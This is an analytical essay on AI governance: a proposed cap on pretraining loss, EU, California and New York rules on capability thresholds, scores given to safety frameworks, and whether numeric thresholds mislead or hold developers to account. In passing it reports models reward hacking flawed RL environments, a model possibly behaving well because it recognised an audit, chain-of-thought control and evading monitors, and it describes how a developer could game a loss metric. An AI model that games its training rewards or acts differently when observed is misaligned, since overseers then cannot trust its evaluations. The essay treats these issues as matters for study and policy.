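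The record since 2023 suggests that a given fall in pretraining loss can correspond to very different gains in capability at different times. Mowshowitz noticed that OpenAI's loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. During that period, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on Epoch's capability index began rising about 90 percent faster in April 2024, roughly when developers turned to reasoning models and RL. In 2026, by contrast, METR found that OpenAI's loss had been falling about 4 to 10 times faster since the start of the year, but that scores on the index had not sped up to the same degree.

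Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much progress a cap would leave. Ivanov took 19 reasoning models whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) are public, released between January 2025 and July 2026. For each one, Ivanov measured the loss of the pretrained model underneath, corrected for differences in tokens, and fitted an equation of this form:

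index score = *a* + *b* × loss + *c* × release date

The coefficient *c*, which shows how fast scores rise when loss stays the same, was 6.9 points a year, with a 95 percent interval from 4.8 to 9.0. The best open-weight models as a group improved by 13.3 points a year, so about 52 percent of that progress would have continued at a fixed loss. The result was much the same whether Ivanov measured loss on code, web pages or other text, which weakens Ord's worry about using code.

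If the same holds for the leading companies, a cap could at most halve the rate of progress. Ivanov isn't sure that it does, and the estimate could be too high or too low. Under a cap, developers would move money and staff from pretraining to later stages, which would then improve faster. But developers of open-weight models can train them on the answers of stronger closed models, and a cap on those stronger models would leave less to copy. Halving the rate could still be worthwhile, and Ivanov thinks it might even be the right amount.

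Caputo (2025) raised this problem before Pachocki's proposal, warning in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that governments were writing laws on the assumption that larger pretraining runs were the path to more advanced AI, just as companies were turning to other methods.

### Raising the loss without weakening the model

Kaplan's second objection was that developers could manipulate the number, a case of Goodhart's law. A developer under a loss cap would want its loss to look higher than it should, and Kaplan listed several ways to make it look higher without making the finished model worse. The developer could change how it reduces the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the model) near the end of pretraining, train the model partly on some other objective, or leave the test text in a format that the model hasn't learned to expect.

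Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. It gives Z a probability of zero, so its loss on any text with a Z is infinite, but it could be brilliant in every other way. A milder version would be harder to notice. Suppose a model has a loss of 0.70 and the test code marks indentation in a way that was missing from its training data. If this makes the model give one token in every hundred a probability 400 times too low, each of those tokens adds about 6 units to the total, and the average rises by 0.06, to 0.76. Measured by loss, the developer has gone back to GPT-6.2 Astra's level, but later training could teach the model the format in very little time.

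Loss can also mislead when nobody is manipulating it, because it heavily penalises confident mistakes. Suppose two models answer 100 two-choice questions. The first gives the right answer a probability of 90 percent on 80 questions and 40 percent on the other 20. The second gives it 99 percent on 90 questions and 1 percent on the other ten. The second model gets 90 questions right and the first gets 80, but the second has the higher loss, at 0.47 against 0.27. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves more generally that perplexity favours a more confident model only if its accuracy has risen to match. Under a cap on loss, an accurate but overconfident model would therefore look weaker than it was.

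Kaplan's strongest point is that a company could make its pretraining loss look worse with almost no harm to its business, because customers don't buy a model for its loss. To make its score on a capability index look worse, the company would have to sell a weaker product or lie about the results, and an auditor would be more likely to catch the lie. Zach Stein-Perlman, who had criticised Anthropic's policy changes in 2024, made a similar objection to Manheim's post within hours of the proposal. Manheim conceded that a company could easily worsen its loss on a particular text on purpose, but still thought loss harder to manipulate than most of the alternatives.

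Outside evaluators could make this manipulation harder, but they would need to test the pretrained model on texts they chose, in several formats, and see how the company had trained it. If a company reported only its own loss on its own code, others would have to trust the company.

### Which stage of training is riskier?

The third objection was that a cap could make AI more dangerous. Kaplan expects developers who can't improve pretraining to put smaller models through much more RL, or even to move ordinary text prediction into the RL stage, where the cap wouldn't cover it. He wrote that this "may be a more dangerous path".

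His reason is that RL rewards results. Anthropic trains its models in thousands of RL environments, simulated tasks with a way of scoring success. If a flaw in one environment lets a model score well by cheating, heavy training in that environment can teach the model to pursue high scores in general. Anthropic has evidence that flawed environments contributed to some recent incidents of misaligned behaviour.

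Kaplan also gave figures from an automated audit of four Claude models that went through their later training at about the same time. Lower scores mean less misaligned behaviour. Haiku 5.5, the smallest, scored 3.19, Sonnet 5.5 scored 3.10, Opus 5.5 scored 2.79, and Fable 5.2, which has the strongest pretraining, scored 2.67. Kaplan takes this as a sign that stronger pretrained models learn more from alignment training.

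He called the evidence preliminary, and it only weakly supports his conclusion. Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness that it might be in a test, so it may have behaved well partly because it recognised the audit. The comparison shows what happened when pretraining improved, so it doesn't test Kaplan's warning about what happens when a company keeps pretraining fixed and increases RL. To test that, Anthropic could take one pretrained model, give copies different amounts of RL, and audit each copy.

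Pachocki's concern, by contrast, supports a limit, since stronger pretraining lets models do more without visible reasoning. Kaplan acknowledged the evidence for this. OpenAI had reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought was somewhat harder to read, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 was better than earlier models at controlling its chain of thought when asked to. He answered that better pretraining also improves the models developers use as monitors, and judged that capping pretraining while leaving RL unrestricted was the greater risk.

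The two companies therefore disagree about which stage of training is more likely to produce a model that people can't supervise. If Pachocki is right, a loss cap limits the more worrying stage, pretraining, and it's tolerable that the cap doesn't cover RL, but if Kaplan is right, the cap pushes developers toward RL, the worse stage. Neither company has published an experiment that compares the two risks directly.

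### Several measures instead of one

Before Kaplan replied, Mowshowitz had complained that Anthropic preferred capability tests but had not named a concrete alternative to loss. Kaplan proposed keeping loss as an early warning and adding an index of overall capability after training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI speeds up AI research and how involved people remain. These proposals overlap with Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which covers AI's share of the company's research, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power.

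Combining measures can catch models that a single measure would miss. With limits of 0.89 on loss and, say, 145 on the index, GPT-4.5 would have crossed the first and o3 the second, while GPT-4o and o1 would have crossed neither. But developers would have to agree on every limit, and on whether crossing one was enough to make them stop.

Scores on the index are also hard to compare, because Anthropic tested Claude models in their best internal configuration but OpenAI's models in their public one. And a developer can't know the score until it has finished the model, whereas it can watch the loss during pretraining. By the time the index shows that a model is over the limit, the company's staff may already be using it and someone could steal it.

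Kaplan proposed two arrangements to deal with this. First, independent evaluators would work inside each company, with access like that of its staff, and test models before release. Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to this. Second, a company would wait some days after finishing a new frontier model before using it for AI research, to give evaluators time to examine it.

Ajeya Cotra of METR called perplexity "a natural metric to track and create limits around". Others doubted that developers should pace AI by limiting what their models can do. Stein-Perlman argued that a company under such a limit would keep discovering better training methods, and could use them all at once when the limit ended or a rival stole them. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that Kaplan raised a similar problem with a limit on pretraining. Lorica planned to watch how much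 of the development work AI does and whether monitoring improves.

Stein-Perlman also saw no way, now or soon, to get strong evidence that it was safe to resume. Pachocki's milestone is supposed to provide that evidence. Stein-Perlman preferred caps on computing power or, failing that, delays before deployment. Kaplan thinks a company could stay at the frontier without any single training run above 10^26 operations, but he also calls computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and RL all need it. A cap on total computing power would therefore restrict a company far more than a cap on each run.

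Manheim wanted developers to stop all training until they had agreed on rules. Anthropic chose a much shorter delay. On November 30, Amodei announced that the company would put off pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks and spend the time on security and alignment research. Evaluators inside the company could confirm the delay from its training records without measuring the model's capability.

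## What regulators and outside graders ask for

OpenAI and Anthropic were arguing over limits that developers would agree on among themselves. Governments have also begun to regulate how developers set capability thresholds. The European Union asks for risk levels that are "measurable". California and New York give figures for the harm they want to prevent, but let each developer write its own capability thresholds.

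### The EU's risk tiers

The EU's AI Act places duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models, with extra duties for models that pose "systemic risk". These duties took effect on August 2, 2025, and a developer can show that it meets them by following a voluntary code of practice, as ALLAI's *GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) explains. Following the code isn't conclusive proof of compliance. As adopted, the Act allowed the European Commission to start fining these companies on August 2, 2026.

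*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out what a signatory's safety framework must contain. For each systemic risk, the signatory must define measurable "systemic risk tiers", which are close to what other frameworks call capability thresholds. It must define them by what models can do, though it may add other metrics, such as estimates of risk. At least one tier must be one that the model has not reached. A signatory may use other criteria where tiers don't suit a risk, but not for the risks that the code lists by name.

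The requirement to have a tier that none of a signatory's models has reached matters more as models improve. OpenAI's framework has only two levels, and its model Astra reached the upper one for cybersecurity in September 2026. A signatory in that position would have to define a further tier and describe the safeguards that tier would need. The code also calls for signatories to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached.

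Developers decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that they can't adjust their tolerance just before a release, because they have to define the tiers in advance. This is somewhat optimistic, since a signatory may update its framework if it records the change and the reasons in a changelog. Anthropic also published a changelog when it rewrote its higher biology threshold, weeks before it judged that Claude Mythos 5 was below the new version.

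Signatories must also leave a safety margin to allow for weak elicitation, improvements after testing, and safeguards that fail. The code doesn't specify how large the margin must be. This avoids the false precision of Anthropic's old sixfold buffer, but it also means that the EU's AI Office, which receives the frameworks, has no figure to hold companies to.

### What counts as measurable

The code's glossary defines more than 30 terms, but not "measurable". Some of the definitions are very exact. For example, "non-state external threats" are attackers comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on an operation.

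The code supports a loose reading of "measurable", in which a tier can be a description if a test can show whether a model has reached it, more than a strict reading, in which a tier must contain a quantity. A tier may incorporate estimates of risk, and signatories may express those estimates in words, such as "probability: unlikely" combined with "impact: high". Its suggested methods for evaluating models include attempts by experts to misuse them, which don't always produce a score. The code also says that its provisions should be interpreted in light of their purpose, which is to assess and reduce systemic risk.

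But the looser reading must still exclude some descriptions, or the word "measurable" would have no effect. OpenAI's threshold of "meaningful" help for novices might fail even on this reading, because two evaluators could accept the same trial result and still disagree about whether the model had reached the tier. A tier would be measurable on either reading if it specified the task, the people attempting it and the result that counts.

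The code is more demanding about tests than about tiers. It suggests that developers show the quality of their evaluations by using large enough samples, ensuring enough statistical power, and keeping test material out of training data. They must also give the AI Office all the relevant results, with at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. A regulator could use these to tell a good experiment from a poor one. But if a tier is defined only by the words "significantly help", the regulator has no pass mark to apply to the results, however good the experiment is.

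Some details may not be public. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic's 2025 policy referred to a list of specific weapons-related capabilities that would lead the company to strengthen its safeguards, but Anthropic shared the list only with selected organisations. This secrecy is reasonable because such a list could help an attacker. The code partly deals with the problem by giving the AI Office an unredacted copy of each framework within five business days of its approval. The public gets a summary only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

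### California's 50 people and $1 billion

California takes nearly the opposite approach. It requires public frameworks but sets no standard for the thresholds in them. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the state's frontier AI law, enacted that month. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. To meet the definition, the model must have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, evaded control, or carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

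The first figure includes serious injuries as well as deaths, though summaries often shorten it to 50 deaths, as an analysis for the California Legislature does. A mid-2025 version of the bill before the California State Assembly set the figure at 100 people.

These numbers describe the size of the harm, so a developer can't use them to work out which abilities would make it possible. They also aren't a full risk threshold, because the law gives no probability. Suppose one model adds a one-in-a-million chance each year of an attack that kills 60 people, and another adds a one-in-a-hundred chance. Both attacks exceed the figure of 50, so only the word "material" distinguishes the two models, and it is as much a matter of degree as "significantly".

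A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework describing how it defines and assesses its capability thresholds. According to the Legislature's analysis, the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for these disclosures. But the developer must comply with the framework it publishes, and the state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2 percent of any covered developer's annual revenue.

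This gives a cautious company a reason to write vaguely. If a developer promises stronger safeguards once a model scores 40 percent on a named test, then releases one that scores 45 percent without adding the safeguards, the attorney general only has to compare two figures. If the promise instead takes effect when a model gives "meaningful" help, the attorney general must persuade a court that the help was meaningful. That argument could be a long one, judging by the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, in which OpenAI and a watchdog group read the same duty differently.

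A developer can also replace a promise that has become inconvenient. SB 53 requires it to publish a materially changed framework, with a justification, within 30 days, but the new version can be weaker. So xAI could drop both of its numeric limits in 2026 without breaking the law.

It also matters which document counts as the framework. In December 2025, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. This lets the company use "catastrophic risk" in its ordinary sense in the policy and address the statutory figures in the compliance framework. But a reader who finds a promise in one document can't assume that the state could enforce it under the other.

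SB 53 sets a numeric threshold for computing power. It defines a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Each year, a state department must consider whether to update this definition, taking into account how simple it is to apply and whether people outside the company can verify it. The Legislature did not set these criteria for the capability thresholds.

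The compute figure may already leave out important models. An Anthropic co-founder says most Claude models released in 2026 fall below it. If that account includes every stage of training, the law's definition excludes those models, however capable they are.

### New York asks for detail

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. She objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The version she first signed defined critical harm as 100 or more deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to the firm's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The amended text, in the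 New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, uses California's figures instead and takes effect on January 1, 2027.

| | EU code | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the capability thresholds | The developer | The developer | The developer |
| Standard for the thresholds | Measurable, based on capabilities, with one tier not yet reached | None | None, but the developer must describe "in detail" how it handles them |
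| Figures for harm | None in the definition of systemic risk | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage | The same as California |
| Who sees the framework | The AI Office in full, the public at most in summary | The public, with redactions | The public, with redactions |
| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days | 72 hours |
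| Largest penalty for breaking the developer's own framework | None in the code itself | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

New York's main addition on thresholds is the words "in detail." An early 2025 version of the bill, also from the New York State Senate, went further by requiring developers to write their protocols with enough "detail and specificity" for an outsider to "readily ascertain" whether they had followed them. This effectively called for checkable conditions, though not numbers, but the final law lacks the requirement. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains that a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will have the power to make rules. The office may be able to restore some of the earlier standard by specifying what "in detail" means.

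### A year of "trust but verify"

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, examines how California should carry out SB 53. The state trusts developers to design their own risk management, since they hold much of the expertise, and makes them disclose evidence that officials can use to check their claims. The report defends this approach because rules written too early may lock in policies that don't work, while waiting for better evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm.

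That is a reasonable case for not writing test scores into law, but a weaker one for accepting any threshold a company chooses, because officials can't verify a claim if they can't tell what would make it false. A year after the law passed, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues still list how detailed the frameworks should be among the choices California faces. They also conclude the state needs stronger arrangements for evaluating models. One of them has since joined Anthropic, and another now works for the state office that receives developers' reports.

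Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, and that enforcement would depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. An earlier version of the bill included outside audits, delayed until 2030 to give the auditing industry time to grow. Under the enacted law, developers only have to describe how they use third parties.

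California has since moved toward outside checks. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, November 18, 2026) describes two recently signed laws, one on independent organisations that assess AI systems and one that creates a register of AI auditors. It also announces recommendations that the state, "not companies themselves", should set baseline standards and that models should be tested independently throughout training, development and deployment. The proposals would also let the state order a dangerous model shut down and cap the use of AI to build more powerful AI.

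If lawmakers adopt the recommendations, California will have to decide how to write those standards. Independent testers will need to know which result counts as a failure, and any test named in the standards may be out of date within a year.

### Twelve frameworks, 65 criteria

Outside graders have tried to measure how much the existing frameworks commit companies to do. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria. They all worked at SaferAI, whose Henry Papadatos had criticised Anthropic for dropping its 50 percent rule in 2024. The criteria come from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and each is scored from 0 to 100 percent. A score of 25 percent means the company partly addressed the criterion but gave little information, and 75 percent means it covered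 the criterion well with minor gaps.

The overall scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. A company that adopted the best provision found in any framework for each criterion would score 54 percent. SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24 percent. The study discloses this and publishes the reasons for every score.

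Meta scored highest of the twelve companies on defining risk tolerance, with 22 percent, followed by OpenAI with 16 and xAI with 13. Almost all the others scored below 10. A risk tolerance is the greatest risk a company will accept, so these scores don't rate capability thresholds. Ideally, a risk tolerance combines a probability with a severity of harm, but no company gave such a combination. OpenAI, for instance, puts figures on severe harm but doesn't say what chance of it the company would accept.

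The score is therefore low partly because there is no stated probability, which nobody yet knows how to estimate well, and partly because almost every company scored zero for seeking outside advice on its risk tolerance. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that their criteria are aspirational and that low scores may be natural in such a young field.

### Do the graders reward numbers?

The study criticizes companies for using words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without measurable conditions, "quantitative or qualitative". By that standard, a description that observers can check should score as well as a number, but the scores only partly reflect this.

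Meta scored 75 percent on whether a company had set out its tolerance at least in words, because it listed the outcomes it wants to prevent in each area. xAI gave figures (more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage) but scored 50 percent because it had no tolerance for loss of control. So the graders didn't prefer numbers here. They rewarded Meta for covering every risk, not for stating conditions that could be checked. One of its outcomes is "widespread economic damage" from large-scale fraud, and "widespread" is no easier to check than "severe".

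The scores for capability thresholds written in words followed a similar pattern. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta each scored 50 percent for having several levels that lead to different responses, while Google DeepMind scored 25 percent for mostly having one. Extra levels are useful, but they don't help two observers agree on whether a model has reached any of them. The study says it assesses whether a commitment is present, not how good it is.

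Other criteria specifically reward numbers. The graders scored quantitative capability thresholds separately, and eight of the twelve companies got 10 percent or less. A company could therefore lose marks for having no figures, even if all its descriptions were easy to test.

The graders also had trouble classifying the numeric limits they found. They gave no company more than 10 percent for numeric limits on how well its safeguards must work, and wrote that none specified a measurable one. Yet xAI's limit on restricted queries was largely of this kind, though the graders may have counted it as a measure of the model's danger instead. Even with two numeric limits, xAI scored only 21 percent for analysing and evaluating risk, the same as Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and less than OpenAI and Meta.

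The Future of Life Institute compared the 2025 frameworks and classed the thresholds of Anthropic and OpenAI as primarily qualitative, each with one exception, and those of Google DeepMind and Meta as qualitative. It called Anthropic's thresholds "not directly measurable" and found no clear mapping from Anthropic's or OpenAI's thresholds to particular tests. The institute's standard seems stricter than the EU code's. The institute also summarizes the code as requiring measurable thresholds of acceptable risk, but the code requires only that the tiers be measurable.

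The two exceptions are quantitative but hard to measure. Anthropic's threshold is a thousandfold increase in effective compute in one year, and OpenAI's is a fivefold speed-up in AI research. An evaluator could more easily test many of the thresholds that the institute classed as qualitative.

xAI was the only company whose limits the institute classed as quantitative throughout, and it still found fault with them. The company had not tied either limit to a particular way that harm might happen, or specified which safeguards a bad result would trigger.

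## Do numbers mislead or hold developers to account?

Outside graders mark companies down for thresholds without figures, but Microsoft defends verbal descriptions because they are flexible. Supporters of figures argue that they help hold developers to account, while those who prefer words worry mainly about false precision, which means stating a quantity more exactly than the evidence allows.

### The accountability argument

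The argument for numeric thresholds is that a promise binds a developer only if outsiders can tell when it takes effect, and that a threshold in words leaves that judgment to the developer, who benefits from deciding that the threshold hasn't been reached.

Nobody can enforce a promise without knowing when it applies, but the "outsiders" who need to know don't have to be the public. A regulator with an unredacted framework, or an evaluator working inside the company, may be able to see that a model has met a condition when ordinary readers can't. Even a visible breach changes a company's behaviour only if somebody can impose consequences for it. Anyone could see that xAI's coding model exceeded the company's limit on dishonesty, and xAI released it anyway.

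A threshold in words can leave more or less to the developer's judgment, depending on the wording. A threshold defined as breaking into a named web browser leaves far less room for argument than one defined as giving "meaningful" assistance. Numerical thresholds also leave developers plenty to decide, including which tasks to use and how to elicit the model's capabilities.

Anthropic's threshold for automated research centres on a doubling of the rate of progress. The company concluded that its models of July 2026 had not reached it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low but found it "plausible" that the models had crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR could not give a firmer answer even after seeing extensive non-public data. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D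 Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. The threshold specified how much acceleration would count, but nobody could measure acceleration well enough to apply it.

Ajeya Cotra of METR, writing in a personal capacity, also objects to vague claims. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that what companies say about losing control of AI is too imprecise for anyone to "verify" or "disprove". But Cotra proposes that companies and outside investigators publish more evidence, because there is not yet enough shared understanding to write good standards.

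### When crossing a threshold is expensive

A developer gains from judging that its model hasn't reached a threshold yet, even when the threshold is numeric. GovAI reports that Anthropic cited this incentive as a reason for rewriting its policy in February 2026.

That incentive exists whatever form the threshold takes. With a description, the company can argue that the help isn't significant. With a score, it can test less thoroughly, put off the test, change the grading or, as xAI eventually did, withdraw the limit.

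The old policy also let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to cross the same threshold without equivalent safeguards. GovAI argues that if Anthropic had kept its promise to pause and relied on this escape clause, it would have had a reason to claim that its own model added little risk, even when that was false.

The record fits this account fairly well. Anthropic and OpenAI both applied stronger safeguards to models they were unsure about when the safeguards weren't too burdensome. OpenAI's decision to rate Astra "Critical", which carries the company's heaviest duties, is less of an exception than it seems. OpenAI announced the rating four days after saying that its new security requirements were in place, so it had already done much of the work the rating required.

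Anthropic responded by dropping its promise to pause. Crossing a threshold now has lighter consequences for the company, so it is less tempted to deny that a model has crossed, but the threshold is also less useful to everyone else. GovAI came to see the change more favourably than it had at first, because it preferred honesty about constraints to commitments that a company wouldn't keep. It still objected that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact.

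A developer could instead face a financial penalty for wrongly judging that a model has not reached a threshold. *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) suggests tying a developer's financial obligations to how accurately it classifies its models. This would address the incentive directly, but somebody would have to discover the error. If a company wrongly clears a model and no attacker happens to use it, the mistake may never be noticed.

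Another remedy is to have one organisation run the test and another bear the consequences. A number helps here because an outside tester can run a fixed test and report the score without having to share the company's view of what "significant" means. A numeric threshold adds much more accountability in this case than when the developer chooses the test, runs it and reports the result.

### The false-precision argument

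The opposing argument is that a test score is exact even though its connection to harm is inexact, and readers mistake that exactness for knowledge. On this view, it is more honest to state thresholds in words.

Kasirzadeh explains the weak connection using the social science concept of a measurement model, which links something people can't observe to things they can. In version 1.0 of Anthropic's policy, the unobservable quantity was catastrophic risk, and the observable ones included test scores and the results of attempts to misuse the AI model. A measurement model needs validity and reliability, which means that different evaluators would get the same result.

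Numbers mostly make results more consistent. Two teams that give a model the same 200 questions will get similar scores, but both will misjudge the danger if the questions have little to do with it. Kasirzadeh also objects to figures without a stated justification. Anthropic had defined a catastrophe partly as thousands of deaths, and Kasirzadeh asks whether the line should be at 10,000, 100,000 or higher. A company can more easily argue for a figure that benefits it if nobody has given a reason for the current one.

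But the uncertainty about how results relate to harm comes from the test, so a company that states its threshold in words faces it too. To decide whether a model can "significantly help" a novice, Anthropic also had to infer from essays and question sets what might happen in a real attack, though that reasoning doesn't appear in the wording of the threshold.

Prose can also sound more certain than it should. In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer argue that five frameworks published between 2023 and 2025 do this. They wrote the essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI, but the views are their own. They added the qualifications they thought were missing to sentences from the frameworks, so that claims stated as fact became the companies' opinions. Where Anthropic had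 stated that its ASL-2 safeguards were appropriate for all its current models, they inserted "we believe". They changed Google DeepMind's reference to models that pose severe risks to models that the company assesses to pose such risks.

They insist on this because a test gives only a lower limit on what a model can do. Elicitation may have been weak, or the model may have hidden its abilities. Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco (2026), in *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, similarly fault benchmarks for missing how models "perform for the test". Even a very good result can leave the upper limit unknown. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities without more hard tasks.

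Collman and colleagues still want each company to estimate the probability of catastrophe from its work, "even if that number is itself a guess". The company should estimate it before and after safeguards, and include dangers that nobody has identified. A company that knew very little would have to publish a very wide range, and readers could see how little it knew.

This answers the claim that words are more honest, but it doesn't show that the estimates would be reliable. Collman and colleagues point to NASA, which publishes its estimated chances of catastrophic failure and the levels at which it would stop. But NASA has many rocket launches to learn from, and nobody has a record of AI catastrophes. Two well-informed people could honestly put the same risk at 1 in 10 and 1 in 10,000, and a regulator still wouldn't know what to do.

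### What forecasters lose by rounding

Research outside AI has tested whether information is lost when words replace numerical judgments. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (2018), Friedman, Baker and colleagues used 888,328 numerical probability forecasts from a tournament on world politics. They rounded the forecasts to match verbal categories, including the seven that American intelligence analysts are supposed to use, and checked against what later happened to see how much accuracy was lost.

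A common measure of accuracy is the Brier score. It is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with 1 for an event that happens and 0 for one that doesn't, so a lower score is better. Suppose an event has a 95 percent chance of happening and a forecaster says exactly that. The forecaster's expected score is:

0.95 × (1 − 0.95)² + 0.05 × (0 − 0.95)² = 0.0475

If a forecaster can only choose "low", "medium" or "high", and each word covers a third of the scale, "high" counts as a forecast of 83 percent, the midpoint of its range. For an event with a 95 percent chance, this rounding raises the expected Brier score to 0.061, about 29 percent worse than a forecast of 95 percent. For an event with an 80 percent chance, it makes the score less than 1 percent worse. Rounding therefore worsens the score most when a forecaster has good reason to be confident.

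Friedman and colleagues found that rounding consistently made the forecasts less accurate. The loss was larger with fewer categories, and the best forecasters lost the most accuracy. The result did not depend on extreme probabilities or on events in the near future. The study is good evidence against the common argument that precise probabilities in foreign policy are arbitrary detail.

A company could apply the finding to its own doubts about a model. "We cannot rule it out" might mean that the evaluators see a 5 percent or a 60 percent chance that the model has reached the threshold. If the evaluators have any skill at estimating that chance, publishing only the phrase loses information.

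However, the study doesn't support putting a benchmark score in a threshold. No event will show whether a cutoff of 50 percent on a set of questions was right, because the cutoff isn't a forecast. Friedman and colleagues could measure accuracy only because the questions in the tournament had answers. Evaluators usually get no such answer about whether a model could significantly help a novice make a weapon, so they can't learn from their mistakes.

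Companies could partly fix this by asking evaluators to forecast outcomes that can be checked later, such as the result of a planned laboratory trial or the next model's score on a difficult test. After a few dozen forecasts, readers would know which evaluators' probabilities to take seriously. Such a record would be useful because even specialists can be badly wrong. In one case, biosecurity specialists expected models to match a team of virologists only after 2030, though existing models already did.

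### How people read "likely"

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate research for governments, gives its probability words fixed meanings. "Likely" means a probability of at least 66 percent, and "very likely" means at least 90 percent. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, gave 223 volunteers sentences from the panel's 2007 report and asked what probabilities they thought the words meant. Some volunteers saw only the sentences, some also had the panel's definitions, and others saw the numerical range printed in each sentence.

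The volunteers read the words as closer to 50 percent than the panel intended, and their readings differed a good deal from one another. Having access to the definitions did not solve the problem, but printing the range next to the word brought their readings closer to the intended ones. In *The Interpretation of IPCC Probabilistic Statements Around the World* (2014), Budescu, Por and colleagues found the same pattern among more than 10,000 people in 24 countries.

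This research applies quite directly to Anthropic's assessments. One main claim in its *Risk Report* (2026) is that hidden, severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is "very unlikely". The report supports this with four narrower claims, two that such misalignment is "unlikely" and two that it is "somewhat unlikely".

Whether these add up to "very unlikely" depends on what the words mean and how much the evidence overlaps. Suppose "unlikely" means 20 percent and "somewhat unlikely" means 35 percent, and that each claim started from even odds. If the four bodies of evidence are independent, together they bring the probability down to about 2 percent. If they all reflect the same observations, it might be no lower than 20 percent. Anthropic's figures would help readers judge which case is closer to the truth, which is hard to do from the words alone.

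The lesson is harder to apply to a capability threshold. "Likely" refers to a probability between 0 and 100 percent, so an author can simply add a range. "Significantly help" has no scale until someone chooses the people, the task, the baseline, and whether to measure a ratio or a difference. The volunteers were also ordinary readers. Specialists who apply a term every few months may come to agree on what it means, though their agreement does little to help outsiders understand it.

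If the company can choose a scale, the studies suggest that it should put the figure in the threshold itself, because readers made poor use of definitions kept elsewhere. Neither line of research tested whether people trust exact numbers too much, so that part of the false-precision argument is still plausible.

### From a test score to a probability of harm

If the link between scores and harm is the weak point, researchers can try to model it. In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), Jackson, Raman and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, propose doing this with Bayesian networks. They criticise existing thresholds both for words like "meaningful" and for yes-or-no cutoffs that ignore probability.

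A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables joined by arrows. An arrow from one variable to another means that the first affects the probability of the second. To build one for a threshold, a team goes through these steps:

1. Break the threshold into parts, and break each part into variables with a few possible states. For example, the quality of a malicious email might be either ordinary or expert.
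2. Draw the arrows.
3. Give each variable without incoming arrows a probability for each state. Give every other variable a table of probabilities that depend on the variables pointing to it.
4. Compute the probability of the outcome, and update it when new evidence arrives.
5. Check the structure and results against expert opinion, other measures of risk and later incidents.

The team's example is phishing, in which criminals send deceptive messages to steal passwords or money. They cite an experiment in which a fully automated AI system got 54 percent of recipients to click, matching human experts, compared with 12 percent for ordinary phishing messages.

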